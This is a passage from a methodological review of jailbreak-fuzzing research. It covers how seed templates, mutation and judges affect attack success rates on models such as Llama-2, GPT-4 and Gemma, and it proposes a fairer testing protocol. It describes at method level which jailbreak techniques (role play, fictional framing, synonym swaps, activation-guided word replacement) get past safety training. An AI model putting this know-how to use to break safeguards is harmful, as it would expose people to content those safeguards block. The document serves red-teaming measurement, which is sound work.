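Smaller, simpler seeds can work better than larger or more elaborate ones. In *DIAR*, a small study, Hussain and Alipour (2021) cut a 133,432-byte file to 1,024 bytes while keeping at least 75% of its code coverage. In three 24-hour runs on readelf, a tool that inspects compiled programs, the short version led to 266 crashes and the original to one. On an XML parser, where they cut a 119-byte file to 19 bytes, neither version caused a crash and the shorter one reached slightly less code. The study used only one file per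 program, so this is only an indication, but long jailbreak templates may well have a similar problem if the mutator model makes its changes in passages that don't affect the target model's decision.

For jailbreaks, *OrchJail* (2026) reports a milder effect. It fuzzes agents that turn text into images using other software tools, and it normally starts from prompts designed to exploit how the agent combines those tools. When the researchers started from the plain harmful requests instead, the success rate fell slightly and the number of queries rose. They attribute the extra queries to having fewer early successes to learn from. In each round, a language model ranks the mutated prompts, which gives the fuzzer some guidance before its first success. That may be why poor seeds reduce its performance less than they reduce GPTFuzzer's on a single question.

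### How public templates age

A collection of templates also becomes less effective as developers update their models. Yu and colleagues ran their 77 templates on two versions of ChatGPT released three months apart in 2023. For the average question, 51.6 templates worked on the March version and 22.4 on the June version. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points, while nine templates improved, most of them only slightly.

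The update more than halved the number of templates that worked on a typical question, and so also the share of good starting points for a fuzzer, but the usual success measures barely changed. All 100 questions could still be broken, and the number of templates that broke nothing stayed at three. The top-1 ASR, the success rate of the best template, fell only from 100% to 99%, so a developer who looked at that measure alone would have concluded that the update had achieved nothing.

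This trend continues in newer models, but unevenly. *NeuronFuzz* tested 64 public templates with 100 questions on five open models, and also ran LLM-Fuzzer on each model.

| Target model | Released | Success of the unmodified templates | Questions broken by LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 25% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | January 2025 | 18% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 36% | 100% |
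| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | April 2026 | 4% | 49% |

The two success rates in this comparison probably count different things. The paper defines its success rate as a share of questions but says that the figure for the templates covers all 64 × 100 samples. In a separate test in the same paper, 39% of 4,000 prompts, each using one randomly chosen template, succeeded against Gemma-3-4B. If single templates work that often, at least one of the 64 should work on nearly every question, so the 36% is almost certainly a share of attempts. The 0% for GPT-OSS-20B could then be rounded down from as many as 31 successes in 6,400 attempts, enough to jailbreak the model on some of the questions before any fuzzing.

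Read this way, the figures can be compared with those from 2023, when the hand-written templates succeeded in 74% of attempts on Vicuna-7B, 29% on ChatGPT and 1.2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Only large differences are informative, because the questions, judges and exact templates differ. But Llama-2-7B-Chat seems to have resisted such templates far better than three models released one to two years later. Newer models are not necessarily more resistant, and much depends on how the developer trained the model.

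Comparisons within one developer's models give a clearer picture. Google's small Gemma models went from 36% to 4% in about a year. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer releases, most clearly within the same family. But it also found that once a jailbreak gets past the safety training, larger models can be more vulnerable because they are better at carrying out complicated instructions.

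The age of the templates also matters. The 64 templates come from a public copy of JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site is no longer maintained, and archived votes show that its users' preferences kept shifting during 2023. Votes measure popularity, not success, but users had evidently begun moving to other templates even then. Testing this collection in 2026 shows how well models resist prompts that developers have had three years to study, but it is weak evidence of how well they resist the prompts people share today.

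Old templates can still be useful as seeds. LLM-Fuzzer, which also depends on hand-written templates, succeeded on about half of the questions on the two most resistant models, where unmodified templates almost always failed. It needed more queries there, averaging 304 replies per success on GPT-OSS-20B and 180 on DeepSeek-R1-14B. Those averages leave out failed searches, so the real difference in effort is larger.

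*NeuronFuzz* also tested how much feedback matters once the seeds have stopped working. It ran three versions of its fuzzer on GPT-OSS-20B, all making small changes to individual words, with the same initial templates and up to 100 rounds per question. With only a verdict of success or failure on each reply, the fuzzer succeeded on 4% of the questions. With a continuous score from the model's internal activity, it succeeded on 21%. When it also used that score to choose which words to replace, it succeeded on 99%. The initial templates alone therefore don't limit the result, even on a model that refuses nearly all of them. But the score requires access to the model's internals, which testers of commercial services don't have, so the quality of the seeds remains one of the few things they can improve.

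Seeds that work well on one model may not help much with its successor. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models with 1 billion parameters each. Some shared the same pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and differed only in the order of the examples in the later safety training. In pairs of these models, the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of cases. The figure dropped to 27% for pairs pretrained separately on the same data, with different random starting points and data orders.

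Part of this instability is measurement noise, because each template's success rate is based on only 5 to 24 prompts. But the noise affects both kinds of pair, so it can't easily explain the drop from 67% to 27%. The models are also tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain whether larger ones vary as much. Large differences between templates were more stable. When one template led another by more than 20 percentage points, repeating the pretraining reversed their order in about 9% of cases, compared with 25% for leads of 10 to 20 points.

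A tester can therefore expect a template that is far ahead of the rest to remain useful on a retrained model, but the list of the five best templates is likely to change. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on only 20% of the questions, so no template could lead another by more than 20 points. For such a model, a tester may have to repeat the 7,700 queries used to rank templates after the next major retraining.

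## Starting without known jailbreak templates

Public templates age, and ranking them for a new model can take thousands of queries. Several researchers have therefore built fuzzers that make their own seeds. Papers on these tools tend to merge three claims:

- The fuzzer needs no file of existing templates.
- It needs no human knowledge of how jailbreaks work.
- It finds new kinds of attack.

Suppose a tester deletes all the templates for the bookshop assistant and instead tells a language model to write prompts in which the assistant plays a gossiping librarian. The instruction still contains the templates' idea that role play makes the assistant more likely to reveal what it should withhold. If every successful prompt is some form of role play, the fuzzer has only found new wordings for a kind of attack the tester already knew.

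### PAPILLON's empty pool

PAPILLON (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with an empty seed pool. A helper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo by default, takes the question and writes a template for it. The role-play operator gives the target model a part to play, and the contextualisation operator places the question in a fictional scene. The template has a placeholder, but it is tailored to one question, unlike GPTFuzzer's templates, whose operators don't take the question as input.

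In the preliminary phase, the fuzzer makes up to ten attempts at each question. If one succeeds, its template enters the pool and the fuzzer moves on to the next question. The remaining questions then get up to 90 more attempts each. In these attempts, the fuzzer selects templates from the pool with MCTS-Explore and can also use an expand operator, which puts three sentences about the new question in front of a template that has already worked. The preliminary attempts count towards the limit of 100 queries to the target model per question, so the comparison includes the queries used to find the seeds.

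The easy questions supply the seeds for the hard ones, so if no questions are easy, the pool may still be empty when the preliminary phase ends. The search could continue, because role-play and contextualisation need no existing template, but it would amount to repeated sampling from the helper model.

PAPILLON's judge has two stages. A RoBERTa classifier flags harmful replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then scores the flagged ones from 1 to 10, partly on whether they answer the question. A score of 8 or more counts as a jailbreak, and 30 volunteers who checked a sample agreed with all 166 of these verdicts. It is unclear which judge was used for the final results, because the main text names GPT-4 while the appendix defines success by the two-stage judge.

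### The comparison with GPTFuzzer

Gong and colleagues compared the two fuzzers on questions from AdvBench, with 100 queries per question. Every success rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a set of 50 questions. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. The query averages cover only the questions on which each fuzzer succeeded.

| Target model | GPTFuzzer, success | PAPILLON, success | GPTFuzzer, average queries | PAPILLON, average queries |
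|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 100% | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38% | 58% | 22.9 | 37.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 40% | 100% | 47.8 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco-7B | 18% | 98% | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 88% | 90% | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 80% | 19.6 | 27.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 10% | 82% | 33.2 | 19.0 |

PAPILLON leads by 58 to 80 percentage points on four of the models, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance. On GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap is one question, and the ten-question gap on Llama-2-7B-Chat is borderline. As in the TriageFuzz comparison, a small query budget puts GPTFuzzer at a disadvantage, so the result applies only to short searches. PAPILLON needed only about four queries per success on Vicuna-7B and Baichuan2-7B, so it must have succeeded on most questions in the preliminary phase, before the fuzzer had selected anything from its pool.

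The two systems differ in their seeds, their operators and the length of their prompts, so comparing them in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the empty pool. Gong and colleagues also ran PAPILLON without the preliminary phase. Success fell from 80% to 74% on GPT-4, from 82% to 72% on Gemini-Pro and from 58% to 46% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and by four points or less on the other models. Even the larger drops may be noise. In another test, success on Gemini-Pro fell from 82% to 68% when the limit was raised from 100 to 150 queries. Extra queries can't undo a success, so that 14-point drop evidently has another cause, such as chance or a change in the service.

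Reusing successful templates made a larger difference, at least on GPT-4, where the success rate was 46% without the expand operator and 34% with role-play alone. This fits the finding that GPTFuzzer depends less on its initial seeds when templates that succeed on one question are reused for others. The judge mattered about as much. When RoBERTa alone guided the search, the success rate on GPT-4 halved to 40%, probably because the fuzzer often stopped at a reply that was harmful but didn't answer the question. According to Gong and colleagues, the competing attacks also used GPT-3.5 Turbo for judging, so GPTFuzzer should not have had this handicap.

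The experiments support the claim that a fuzzer can work without a template file, but they don't test whether it can work without human attack knowledge. Gong and colleagues concede that people guide the operators but call this reliance minimal. The instructions are short, yet they tell the helper to use role play and fictional settings, which were already among the best-known jailbreak techniques. No version of PAPILLON has the helper simply reword the question. Public jailbreaks may also enter through the judge's training data, since the paper's threat model allows an attacker to collect them for that purpose.

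If the helper model saw published jailbreaks in training, it could draw on them. Gong and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with two much smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. Success on GPT-4 stayed at 80% with both, and on Gemini-Pro it was 76% with Vicuna and 74% with Guanaco. The method evidently doesn't need a strong helper, which suggests that the instructions account for much of the success. But Vicuna was trained on chatbot conversations that users had shared online, and some of those may well have contained jailbreaks.

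### Assembling prompts from attack classes

The human input is easier to see in an earlier tool, *FuzzLLM*. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that most prompts on the JailbreakChat website had stopped working on the July 2023 version of ChatGPT, and they wanted to test for whole classes of attack instead of individual prompts.

They took three classes from published studies: role play, restrictions on the form of the output, and claims to special privileges. For each class they wrote a general frame with two placeholders, one for the question and one for a "constraint", the detail meant to make the attack work. They picked the constraints from JailbreakChat. They also combined the frames into three pairs and one triple, for seven types of prompt in all, and had ChatGPT rephrase the frames for variety. The program fills the placeholders with different constraints and 24 questions.

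FuzzLLM is a generation-based fuzzer. It builds its prompts in advance and doesn't use the replies to choose what to try next. The results below are the share of prompts that succeeded, so they aren't comparable with PAPILLON's results, which are shares of questions. The GPT models are the August 2023 versions.

| Prompts | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreaks, reworded | 80.3% | 23.1% | 11.9% |
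| FuzzLLM, all seven types | 75.3% | 23.6% | 13.5% |
| FuzzLLM, combined classes only | 85.2% | 30.1% | 19.6% |

Overall, the assembled prompts did about as well as reworded versions of existing jailbreaks. Combining classes helped, although much of the gain on GPT-4 came from one pair. That pair succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% for the other combinations and 4% to 6% for single classes. The judge's error rate, measured on Vicuna's replies, was about 4%, so some or even most of the single-class successes could be judging errors.

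The comparison shows that hand-made parts can replace a collection of complete prompts. It does not show that human knowledge is unnecessary, because people chose the classes, wrote the frames and selected the constraints. The program could produce new texts but not a new class, because the researchers decided in advance which techniques to combine.

### Seeds written by ChatGPT

*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) uses seeds written by ChatGPT. Gohil chose the two most successful of the ten themes in a published classification of jailbreaks, character role play and "assumed responsibility", and had ChatGPT write elaborate stories around one or both. The aim is to keep the themes that worked while replacing the existing texts, which developers may already have used in safety training.

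The fuzzer picks a story, replaces each word with a synonym 25% of the time, inserts a randomly chosen question and sends the prompt. A small classifier judges the reply. If the classifier labels it a jailbreak, the fuzzer becomes more likely to pick the same story again, but it doesn't add the altered version to the pool. Every prompt is therefore an original story with one round of synonym replacement, so improvements can't accumulate.

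JBFuzz succeeded on all 100 questions for eight of nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and on 91 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, 97% of individual attempts succeeded, which left almost nothing for the search to improve. The seed stories must already have worked on nearly every question, so this result is mainly evidence about the seeds. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 34% of attempts succeeded.

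Gohil reports that JBFuzz needed 3.8 queries per question on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 225 for an earlier fuzzer. The 3.8 figure comes from the 380 attempts JBFuzz took to break all 100 questions. But JBFuzz draws questions at random, including those it has already broken. If every question is equally likely to be drawn, even an attack that never failed would need about 519 attempts on average to draw each question at least once. The total of 380 must therefore be partly due to luck, and it is a poor measure of how hard any question was to break.

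The two fuzzers also seem to have been tested on different questions. The earlier fuzzer's results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90% with 345 queries, match LLM-Fuzzer's on its 100 resistant questions. Gohil took his 100 questions from the same source as his 7,700 labelled replies, and Yu and colleagues labelled the same number in 2023. If his questions are the 2023 ones, unmodified templates could already get Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 54 of them.

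In the main experiments, Gohil never runs JBFuzz with human templates instead of generated ones. He gives one example of a public template that failed on GPT-4o and one of a generated story that worked, which illustrates the idea but doesn't measure the effect. His results show that a fuzzer can work without a file of public templates, but not that it can work without attack knowledge, because he chose the themes for their past success. A later version of the paper, *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (2025), presents a different method that uses successful jailbreaks on earlier questions to find jailbreaks for new ones.

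It is more plausible here than with PAPILLON that the model reproduced published jailbreaks from its training data. Gohil says the training data for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though later safety training may still have included jailbreaks. For GPT-4o he gives October 2023, when public jailbreak collections had been online for months. If the ChatGPT that wrote his stories in 2025 had similarly recent data, it could have drawn on those collections without being given a template.

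### Plain requests as seeds

The ablation in *OrchJail* (2026), the fuzzer for image agents, comes closest to removing the seeds. Normally, a language model creates the seeds by rewriting each harmful request to suit a list of the agent's tools. The plain requests never succeeded on the three agents, while the rewritten ones succeeded 4.7% to 6.9% of the time before any mutation.

The generated seeds were better than plain requests but still weak, and the search did almost as well without them, so most of the result must come from the later steps. This is good evidence that the search needs no prepared seeds, at least for these agents. But the ablation removes attack knowledge only from the starting text. The mutation step still has instructions for getting past refusals, and it learns from earlier successes.

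### Where the knowledge enters

| System | Starting material | Attack knowledge from people | Part written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 77 public templates | the templates | rewritten versions |
| FuzzLLM | frames for three attack classes | classes, frames and constraints | rephrased frames |
| JBFuzz | generated stories | two proven themes | the complete stories |
| PAPILLON | empty pool | instructions to use role play and fiction | the complete templates |
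| OrchJail | rewritten requests | instructions to encourage multi-step tool use and avoid refusals | rewritten requests and mutants |

These systems show that a set of complete jailbreaks isn't necessary, but people still supply each system with techniques they expect to work. The "invalid" seeds in the GPTFuzzer experiments were similar, since most had worked on other models. Mutation operators can also contain such knowledge, as do the rules that Shen and colleagues designed for changing chat formats.

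No experiment here tests whether the fuzzers find new kinds of attack. Gong and colleagues had volunteers rate PAPILLON's prompts for readability and for how easily a person could see why they worked, and the prompts matched or beat hand-written ones. But a familiar trick in fluent prose would do well on both. To test for novelty, people would have to sort the successful templates by technique, alongside known jailbreaks, without knowing which system wrote each template. A new kind of attack would fit none of the known categories and still work when someone expressed the same idea in different words.

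### A control for the starting text

To measure what the seeds contribute, a tester would run the same search from three sets of equal size: human templates, generated templates and neutral text. The target model, questions, selection rule and judge would stay the same. The book club letter would work as a neutral template because it has a placeholder but no technique for getting past a refusal. The tester would also need to compare the mutation instructions separately, because an instruction to use role play would turn the neutral letter into a jailbreak template in one step.

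| Starting text | General rewriting instructions | Instructions that name attack techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Human templates | knowledge in the seeds | knowledge in both |
| Generated templates | knowledge in how the seeds were made | knowledge in both |
| Neutral text | no deliberate attack knowledge | knowledge in the instructions |

If neutral text did as well as human templates only when the instructions named techniques, the fuzzer would still rely on human attack knowledge, supplied by the instructions instead of the templates. If neutral text also did as well with general instructions, that would be evidence that a fuzzer can work without human attack knowledge, apart from whatever the mutator model learned in training. The tester could check the effect of that training by repeating the run with a mutator model whose training data, including its safety training, ends before public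 jailbreaks appeared.

All six versions would need the same total limit on model calls, including those used to make and test the seeds. For example, the limit could be 10,000 calls, excluding the mutator and judge calls that all versions need during the search. Generating 77 templates with one call each and trying each template on 20 questions would use 1,617 calls and leave 8,383 for the search. An untested human collection would leave all 10,000. If the tester first checked which human templates work on the target model, those queries would count too, as would the calls used on generated seeds that were tried and discarded. PAPILLON already counts its preliminary queries to the target model, but JBFuzz's query figures exclude the generation of its stories.

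## Excluding questions that were already broken before fuzzing

Even with a fair count of model calls, a success rate can overstate a fuzzer's contribution, because it usually includes questions that needed no fuzzing. If the target model answers a question when it is asked directly or placed in a template from the initial collection, the search has added nothing. A tester can identify these questions beforehand and report them separately.

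### Three groups of questions

The tester first sends each question on its own, without a template. The tester then inserts the questions that the model refused into each of the initial seeds, without changing a word of the template. In the bookshop example, the results might look like this:

| Group | What happens before fuzzing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | the assistant answers the plain question | "Does the butler survive?" |
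| Broken by a seed | it refuses the plain question but answers inside the book club letter | "What was the motive?" |
| Resistant | it refuses the plain question and every unmodified template | "Who is the murderer?" |

The first two groups together are the already-broken questions. Suppose a set of N questions contains D that the model answers directly, S that only a seed breaks and R resistant ones, and the fuzzer breaks F of the resistant ones. There are then two success rates:

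raw ASR = (D + S + F) / N

ASR on resistant questions = F / R

The raw ASR credits the fuzzer with every already-broken question. A fuzzer earns this credit if it tries its seeds before changing them, or if the easy questions give way to almost any mutant. A program that changed nothing would score (D + S) / N. If this share is b, the two rates are related as follows:

raw ASR = b + (1 − b) × ASR on resistant questions

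Easy questions therefore raise every fuzzer's score and shrink the differences between fuzzers. When b is 54%, a gap of 50 percentage points on resistant questions becomes 23 points in raw ASR.

### Llama-2 with and without the easy questions

The 54% comes from Yu and colleagues' 2023 seed test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which left 46 questions for the single-question searches. The raw ASR in the table is calculated as the rate a tester would report for a tool that first tried all 77 templates unmodified and then fuzzed the remaining questions from one of the four starting sets.

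| Initial seeds for the fuzzing | Resistant questions broken | ASR on resistant questions | Raw ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fuzzing | 0 of 46 | 0% | 54% |
| Invalid only | 21 of 46 | 46% | 75% |
| All | 43 of 46 | 93% | 97% |
| Valid only | 45 of 46 | 98% | 99% |
| Best five | 46 of 46 | 100% | 100% |

With the weakest starting set, fuzzing broke 21 of the 46 questions that were not already broken, or about 46%. The raw ASR is 75% because it also counts the 54 questions broken before fuzzing began. With only 46 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the fuzzing rate is wide, from about 32% to 60%, and it doesn't account for differences between runs.

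The 2023 multi-question runs included the 54 easy questions, and their published scores don't show how many successes came from each group. The best template from the full collection broke 60 questions. Only 54 questions were easy, so at least six of those 60 were resistant, and they could have included all 46 resistant questions. The template's success rate on resistant questions could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 100%. The best template from the valid seeds broke 47 questions, possibly none of them resistant. The top-5 results are more informative, because the five best templates from the full collection together broke 87 questions, which must include at least 33 of the 46 resistant ones, or 72%.

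On the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, unmodified templates broke all 100 questions, so the resistant group is empty and its ASR is undefined. The raw ASR would be 100% even if no mutant worked, so the share of questions broken does not measure the effect of mutation on this model and question set.

Other measures can still be informative. For example, mutation clearly improved the three invalid seeds for ChatGPT, but it didn't let an attacker get anything more from the model, because the public collection already broke the same questions.

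### The question set for LLM-Fuzzer

For the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues kept drawing questions from two public datasets until they had 100 that no seed broke on either target model. They wanted to show that the fuzzer depends little on its human-written templates, and to make comparisons with other methods fairer by not exploiting templates that already worked. They allowed up to 500 queries per question. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

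| Target model | Questions broken, of 100 | Queries | Tokens per successful template | Cost per successful template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 96.9 ± 1.9 | 225 ± 39 | 64,000 | $0.048 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 90.0 ± 1.4 | 345 ± 46 | 83,000 | $0.062 |

The unmodified templates can't account for any of the successes on this set, so the result is much stronger evidence that mutation works than a similar rate on an unfiltered set would be.

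Excluding questions that a seed had already broken also changes the comparison with 2023. The earlier raw ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 97%, which would make the newer result of 90% look seven points worse. On questions that no seed had broken, the earlier rate was 93%, and the remaining difference of three points could easily be due to chance. The average number of queries did rise, from 178 to 345, perhaps because the newer questions had also resisted the templates on a second model.

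The paper doesn't state how many questions the researchers drew to find these 100. If they drew 200, the result describes half of the questions in the datasets, but if they drew 5,000, it describes an unusual 2%. In the 2023 test, none of the 100 questions was resistant on ChatGPT, so the true share of resistant questions could be as high as about 3%. If gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 had been just as weak, the researchers would have needed more than 3,000 draws to find 100 suitable questions.

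The filter also has a gap, because Yu and colleagues describe testing the questions only inside templates. They don't report whether either model would have answered any of them without a template.

### Asking the question directly

Asking a question directly may still be worthwhile after 77 jailbreak templates have failed, because a template can also make a refusal more likely, for example if the developer has trained the model to recognise it. *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for comparing attacks on language models, includes plain questions as a baseline called Direct Request. Goel and colleagues' paper on TurboFuzzLLM reprints HarmBench's results for five models and adds its own for the same 200 questions. The last column is calculated from the direct requests.

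| Target model | Direct request | Human templates | TurboFuzzLLM | Questions not answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 83.4% | 100% | 34 |
| R2D2 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 99.5% | 198 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0% | 2.7% | 100% | 130 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 3.9% | 80% | 180 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0% | 1.5% | 97% | 186 |

Zephyr 7B and R2D2 are both based on the open model Mistral 7B, but the HarmBench researchers trained R2D2 specifically to resist attacks. Zephyr answers 166 of the 200 questions without any jailbreak, so the fuzzer can add at most 34 successes, or 17 percentage points. R2D2 answers only two without a jailbreak, so nearly all of TurboFuzzLLM's 199 successes on that model required one. The raw attack success rate is the same for both models, so it doesn't show the main difference between them, which is that R2D2 refuses harmful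 requests by default and Zephyr mostly doesn't.

On the three GPT models, human templates score lower than plain questions. On GPT-4 Turbo the figures are 1.5% and 7%. Part of this gap may come from the way *HarmBench* calculates success. For each question it averages over all the prompts that a method produces:

ASR = (number of successful prompts) / (number of prompts)

A direct request is a single prompt, so its average success rate is the share of questions that the model answers. For human templates, the average is the success rate of a typical template, and the share of questions that at least one template breaks may be far higher. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, only 1.2% of the prompts in the seed test succeeded, but together they broke 54% of the questions. The 1.5% for GPT-4 Turbo therefore means that a typical template makes an answer less likely than asking directly does, but the templates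 together may still break at least as many questions as direct requests.

TurboFuzzLLM's column uses another measure, counting a question as broken if any prompt works within a shared budget of 4,000 queries. The gap between 1.5% and 97% therefore arises partly from comparing an average attempt with the best of many.

These figures raise some doubt about the 100 questions in the LLM-Fuzzer test. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 35% of HarmBench's plain questions, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 came out less than three months later. If the newer version behaved similarly, it might have answered a few of the 100 questions directly, even though they passed the template filter. The fuzzer could then succeed on those questions by making a template shorter or less conspicuous, which brings the prompt closer to the plain question. The number of such questions is unknown, but testing for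 them would have taken only 100 queries per model.

The concern is smaller for Llama-2. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested whether templates also work on other models, with plain questions as a baseline. On the Llama-2 models, the plain questions did worse than Masterkey, whose five rewritten templates together broke fewer than 20% of the questions.

TurboFuzzLLM's warm-up stage comes close to separating the questions that were already broken before fuzzing from the rest. Goel and colleagues say that one of its two benefits is finding questions that the initial templates break, but they report only the overall success rate. The warm-up would also miss some already-broken questions, because it abandons a template after failures on 10% of the questions. With 200 questions in random order, a template that works on only two of them has an 81% chance of failing on the first 20.

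A missed question can then count as a fuzzing success if the fuzzer applies its no-change operator to an original template. The log contains a mutation followed by a jailbreak, although the text has not changed. Testers should therefore compare each successful template with the initial seeds before attributing the jailbreak to fuzzing.

### Repeating the unmodified templates

A prompt that fails once may succeed when it is sent again, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose the bookshop assistant reveals the murderer once in 200 attempts, whichever template the customer uses. If a filter tries each of 77 templates once, there is a 68% chance that all of them fail and the question is classed as "resistant". If the tester then sends another 500 prompts of the same kind, the chance of at least one success is 92%. A program that sent the templates unchanged would therefore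 seem to break 92% of these "resistant" questions, slightly more than LLM-Fuzzer broke on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The example isn't an estimate for Llama-2, where success depended heavily on the template. But the LLM-Fuzzer paper doesn't report repeated trials of the original templates, so its results don't show how many successes came from mutation and how many from making more attempts.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that nobody would accept, one that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Comparing one attempt per original template with 500 attempts by the fuzzer is a similar mistake. They formally describe a jailbreak as a transformation of the original request, which includes the identity transformation, where the request is left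 unaltered. Asking directly is therefore also a method, and a fair comparison gives it as many attempts as the other methods.

They also measured the effect of repetition on 100 harmful requests. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the success rates of individual requests became much more spread out. The filter needs only one attempt to classify a question whose success rate is 0% or 100%. With one attempt, it will misclassify some of the questions in between, and further attempts will break those without any mutation.

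To control for this, the tester can run the fuzzer with mutation switched off. The program still selects from the initial seeds by its usual rule, with the same number of queries and the same temperature as the real search. The seeds should include one extra template that contains only the placeholder, so that the control also repeats the plain question. If the control broke 10 of 46 resistant questions and the fuzzer broke 21, mutation would account for 11 more questions, or 24 percentage points.

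Removing those ten questions and reporting the fuzzer's success rate on the other 36 would repeat the original problem with a stricter filter. The control would have a rate of zero because the tester had selected the questions on which it failed, while the fuzzer would get a fresh set of attempts. The tester should run the control and the fuzzer on the same questions and report both rates.

Repeating a prompt has no effect if the target model always gives it the same reply, as in the 2023 seed test. Even then, a trivial change such as an extra blank line can lead to a different reply. A tester using fixed replies could make such changes in the control, to see whether the fuzzer's rewriting does more than get a different reply by chance.

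### Whose templates define the filter

A filter built from one fuzzer's seeds can favour another fuzzer. Suppose fuzzers A and B have different seeds, each set of seeds breaks 50 of 100 questions without mutation, and both sets break 30 of the same questions.

| Questions removed | Questions left | Broken by A's unmodified seeds | Broken by B's unmodified seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that A's seeds break | 50 | 0 | 20 |
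| Those that B's seeds break | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Those that either set breaks | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If the tester uses only A's seeds to decide which questions to exclude, B starts with a success rate of 40% and A with zero. B could then win the comparison even if none of its mutations helped. Removing the questions that either collection breaks solves this particular problem.

The 100 questions in the 2024 study passed a filter of the first kind, because Yu and colleagues selected them using LLM-Fuzzer's own seeds. The test is therefore demanding for LLM-Fuzzer but may be easier for a tool with different seeds. Anyone who reuses the questions for another fuzzer should first try that fuzzer's unmodified seeds on them. The reverse problem arises when a developer runs a newer tool on unfiltered questions and compares the result with LLM-Fuzzer's published figures, as seems to have happened with JBFuzz.

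Some fuzzers, such as PAPILLON, have no seeds until the run begins. The closest equivalent is the set of prompts that PAPILLON's helper model writes before the fuzzer receives any verdicts. The tester can generate a fixed number of these for each question and include them in the filter.

Even a shared filter isn't completely neutral, because it removes the questions on which the public templates work, and mutants tend to succeed and fail on the same questions as their parents. A fuzzer that makes small changes to public templates therefore loses more of its likely successes than one that uses a different kind of attack. Those lost successes would count as much as any others to an attacker who only wants answers, which is a good reason to publish the raw ASR alongside the rate on resistant questions.

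### Comparing target models

A separate filter for each model creates a different problem. In this invented example, the same fuzzer tests two models on the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Already-broken questions | 20 | 80 |
| Resistant questions | 80 | 20 |
| Resistant questions that the fuzzer breaks | 40 | 8 |
| ASR on resistant questions | 50% | 40% |
| Raw ASR | 60% | 88% |

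Model B looks safer when only resistant questions are counted, although an attacker can get 88 answers from it and only 60 from Model A. The two percentages are measured on different questions. Model B's 20 resistant questions are probably the hardest in the set, while Model A's 80 include many of moderate difficulty.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the distribution of harmful requests as part of what a success rate measures. Two success rates are comparable only if they measure comparable quantities, and a filter that depends on the model gives each model a different distribution of requests. More questions or more runs would make the rates more precise without making them comparable.

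To compare models, the tester can restrict the set to questions that are resistant on all of them. The LLM-Fuzzer questions were resistant to the templates on both targets, so the 97% and 90% refer to the same questions. The weakest model determines how many questions remain in a shared set. If the 2023 comparison had required resistance on ChatGPT as well as Llama-2, none of the 100 questions would have remained. A shared set also covers only the hardest requests, so it can't show how much harmful content a model produces overall. The raw ASR on the full set is better for that, provided the attack and the number of attempts are the same for every model.

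### A protocol for testing

The steps below use a subset of the questions to measure what mutation adds, and the full set to compare the models.

1. Choose the questions, target models, initial seeds and judge before running any fuzzer. Fix the system prompt, temperature and maximum reply length too, and use the same settings throughout. *HarmBench* reports that reply length alone changed success rates by up to 30% when the judge relied on matching phrases.
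2. Ask every model each question directly and record which ones it answers.
3. Combine the seeds of all the fuzzers in the comparison and try each seed, unmodified, on the remaining questions. Don't drop a seed after a few failures. With 77 seeds and 100 questions, this takes at most 7,700 queries per model.
4. Check by hand the replies that made a question count as already broken. If a judge wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 77 attempts would give an unbreakable question an 88% chance of ending up in the wrong group. The workload can be small. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, only 96 replies counted as successes in 2023.
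5. Assign each question to one of the three groups for each model, and list the questions that are resistant on all of them. Publish both before fuzzing starts, and don't move questions between groups afterwards. If too few resistant questions remain, draw more from the same source and report how many were needed.
6. Decide whether the fuzzers may use the already-broken questions during the search, and apply the same rule to all of them. In multi-question mode, easy questions can provide the first successes that guide the search. Leaving them out of the score doesn't require leaving them out of the search, but the queries spent on them still count.
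7. Run each fuzzer and the control without mutation on the same resistant questions, with the same number of queries per question. Compare the text of each successful template with the seeds, and count exact copies as successes of the seeds.
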